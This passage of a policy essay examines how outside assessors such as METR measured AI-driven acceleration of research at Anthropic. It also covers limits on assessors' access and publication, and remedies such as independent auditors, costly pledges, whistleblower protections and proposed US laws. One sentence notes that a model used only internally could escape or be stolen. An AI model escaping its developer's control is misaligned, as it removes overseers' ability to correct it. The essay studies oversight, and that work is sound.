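METR's public evidence comes mostly from an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks.

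METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, that share means AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. Whether AI has doubled the pace therefore depends on how one reads the question. The test in Anthropic's policy is only whether the doubling is plausibly due in substantial part to AI.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure for their own productivity, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. The two figures can both be right, because faster researchers still have to wait for training runs and many of their experiments lead nowhere. A company can therefore learn little about its overall progress by asking people how productive they feel.

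Outsiders had not forecast better than the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's August figure was much closer to METR's eventual estimate than either of those forecasts was. METR's advantage was that it had no stake in which side of the line the answer fell and could compare the private version with the public one.

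*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic did not immediately comment when METR published its review. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, later wrote that he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR. He agreed that AI was accelerating the company's research, but found it "hard to say exactly how much". Five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold. It cited what it expected from future models more than what it had observed in current ones, and its policy allows this.

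### What outside assessors can see and publish

METR's terms changed a lot within about two months. The table compares three of its publications on Anthropic, the second of them by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*:

| Published | What METR worked from | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September, on the model Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of access to the model | Could review and edit it before METR signed off |
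| 20 October, on misalignment | The internal risk report only | Could veto publication or redact anything, but made no redactions |
| 5 November, on the pace of research | Eleven weeks of access to internal data, about fifteen interviews and the private risk report | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

METR (2026) did the September evaluation without payment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) set the new terms, which gave six METR employees access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

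OpenAI made similar arrangements in mid-November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

A developer's right to redact a report can matter more than an evaluator's right to publish it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

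Anthropic has a serious reason for withholding the evidence, since publishing how to make faster progress could make the race more dangerous. But the strongest evidence that AI is speeding up research will often also show how to speed it up, so the company has a stronger reason to withhold the evidence behind more alarming findings. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report, which would let someone with legal authority check the evidence without giving it to competitors.

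Assessors may also become reluctant to offend a company that decides what they see. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers, though they give it free use of their models. Its public disagreements with Anthropic are a good sign. But Anthropic could decline individual requests for data, and an evaluator that loses access can no longer do this kind of work.

A field experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, shows how much such arrangements can matter (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*). Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their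 readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. AI developers could pay into a similar fund and let someone else choose the assessor, although few organizations have the skill to assess an advanced model.

### Giving someone else a say

A developer can also become more reliable without knowing how reliable it is. Suppose it has a 58% chance of delaying a dangerous model, and an outside body must also approve the release. If that body would refuse 90% of the time, the chance that the developer wants to release the model and the body agrees is 0.42 × 0.10, or about 4%. The chance of a delay rises to 96%, slightly above what the leaders had claimed. If the outside body is too close to the company and refuses only 30% of the time, the chance of a delay is 71%.

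These figures assume the developer tries just as hard in both cases. It might become more careless if it thinks the outside body will catch its mistakes.

### Commitments that are costly to reverse

A company can make it expensive to break its own pledges, as an alternative to giving somebody else a veto. It could put money in an account that it forfeits if it breaks a pledge, or sign contracts that would then entitle customers to compensation. In the economic models of the AI race, a promise to go slower can help the company that makes it only if rivals believe it, and they have more reason to believe a promise that is expensive to break.

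Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested this on smokers in the Philippines in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*. They offered some smokers a savings account whose contents would go to charity unless the smoker passed a nicotine test after six months. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than smokers who didn't receive it, and the difference lasted for at least a year. But only 11% of those offered an account opened one. People who trust their own willpower have little reason to risk money on it, so the method may miss those who most need it. Confident executives could decline for the same reason. The forfeit also has to be large, since losing $1 billion won't stop a company that would gain $5 billion by breaking its pledge.

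An easier version is to have people swear to be honest. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) tested 21 such oaths on 21,506 British and American participants. The participants played a game in which they could earn more by evading tax. Ten of the oaths raised compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no clear effect. Experts failed to predict which oaths would work best.

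Moving the signature to the top of a form doesn't seem to help. A famous 2012 paper had reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top instead of the bottom. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, found no effect in six experiments with more than 5,000 people, and the journal later retracted the 2012 paper over fabricated data. An executive who has to sign a specific statement before each release might be somewhat more careful, but nobody in these trials took an oath under pressure from a boss who wanted a different answer, or with billions of dollars at stake.

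The main argument against costly commitments is that the rule a developer commits to may be bad. Anthropic has already had to revise its definition of a "highly capable" model. If it had staked a large sum of money on the first version, it might have had to follow a definition it no longer believed in. A waiting period would avoid some of this problem. A developer that had to give six months' notice before weakening its rules could still correct mistakes, but it couldn't drop a safeguard in the week a rival released a better model.

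### Protecting staff who report problems

Employees often know that a company is breaking its own rules long before outsiders do. Under Anthropic's policy, they can report violations anonymously and choose who receives the report, and the board gets an update every quarter. The company promises to protect them from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company, to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

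These protections help only if employees know enough to object. Until July, Anthropic's policy required it to share the full risk reports with all staff who had ordinary clearance. The policy now guarantees them to only 200 people, while the rest get a lightly redacted version. Anthropic reasonably wants to keep its most sensitive information from leaking, but fewer people will be able to notice if the public version is misleading.

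Rewards seem to make employees more willing to report problems. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where the government is a major customer and whistleblowers can claim a share of the money it recovers, but only 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. Rewards would also be harder to design for AI, because a skipped safety test doesn't produce money to share. Employees who own stock may lose more by reporting a problem than any reward would pay. Some reports will also be mistaken or malicious.

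A company can rewrite its own whistleblower protections, so employees have better reason to trust legal ones. California's Senate Bill 53 already protects some employees of AI developers who report serious dangers.

### Legal duties

A legal duty applies whether or not a company's leaders have judged their own resolve correctly. By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals for regulating AI, none of which had become law. The newsletter Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

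The proposals differ in how much they would leave to developers. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as they would from the outside body in the example above. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintentional harm their models cause to others. It would also let the government limit how fast AI abilities grow.

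Requiring approval for release would not deal with every danger, because a model used only inside a company can help build its successor, escape or be stolen. Anthropic was already using models internally that it had no plans to release. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would be better placed to see such models, but people who work inside a company for years may come to share its view of itself, as auditors can.

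Law is also slow. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Anthropic's models keep improving at twice their earlier rate, they will make as much progress in that time as they used to make in three years. Legislators can partly allow for this by letting a regulator update the tests, but companies will then lobby the regulator, and most people qualified to work there will have come from the companies or hope to join them.

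Rules may also constrain only careful developers, because one that reports its test results honestly could face a delay, while one that tests carelessly finds nothing to report. A regulator could reduce this advantage by running the tests itself or treating an inadequate test as a failed one. It would still have no power over developers in other countries, so the companies' argument against slowing down alone is strongest when their rivals are foreign. Anthropic accepts that outside bodies should ultimately decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough, and says that countries should harmonize their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. Until they do, a national law could leave a country's most cautious companies further behind, though it would at least stop them from justifying a release on the grounds that a domestic rival is about to release the same thing.
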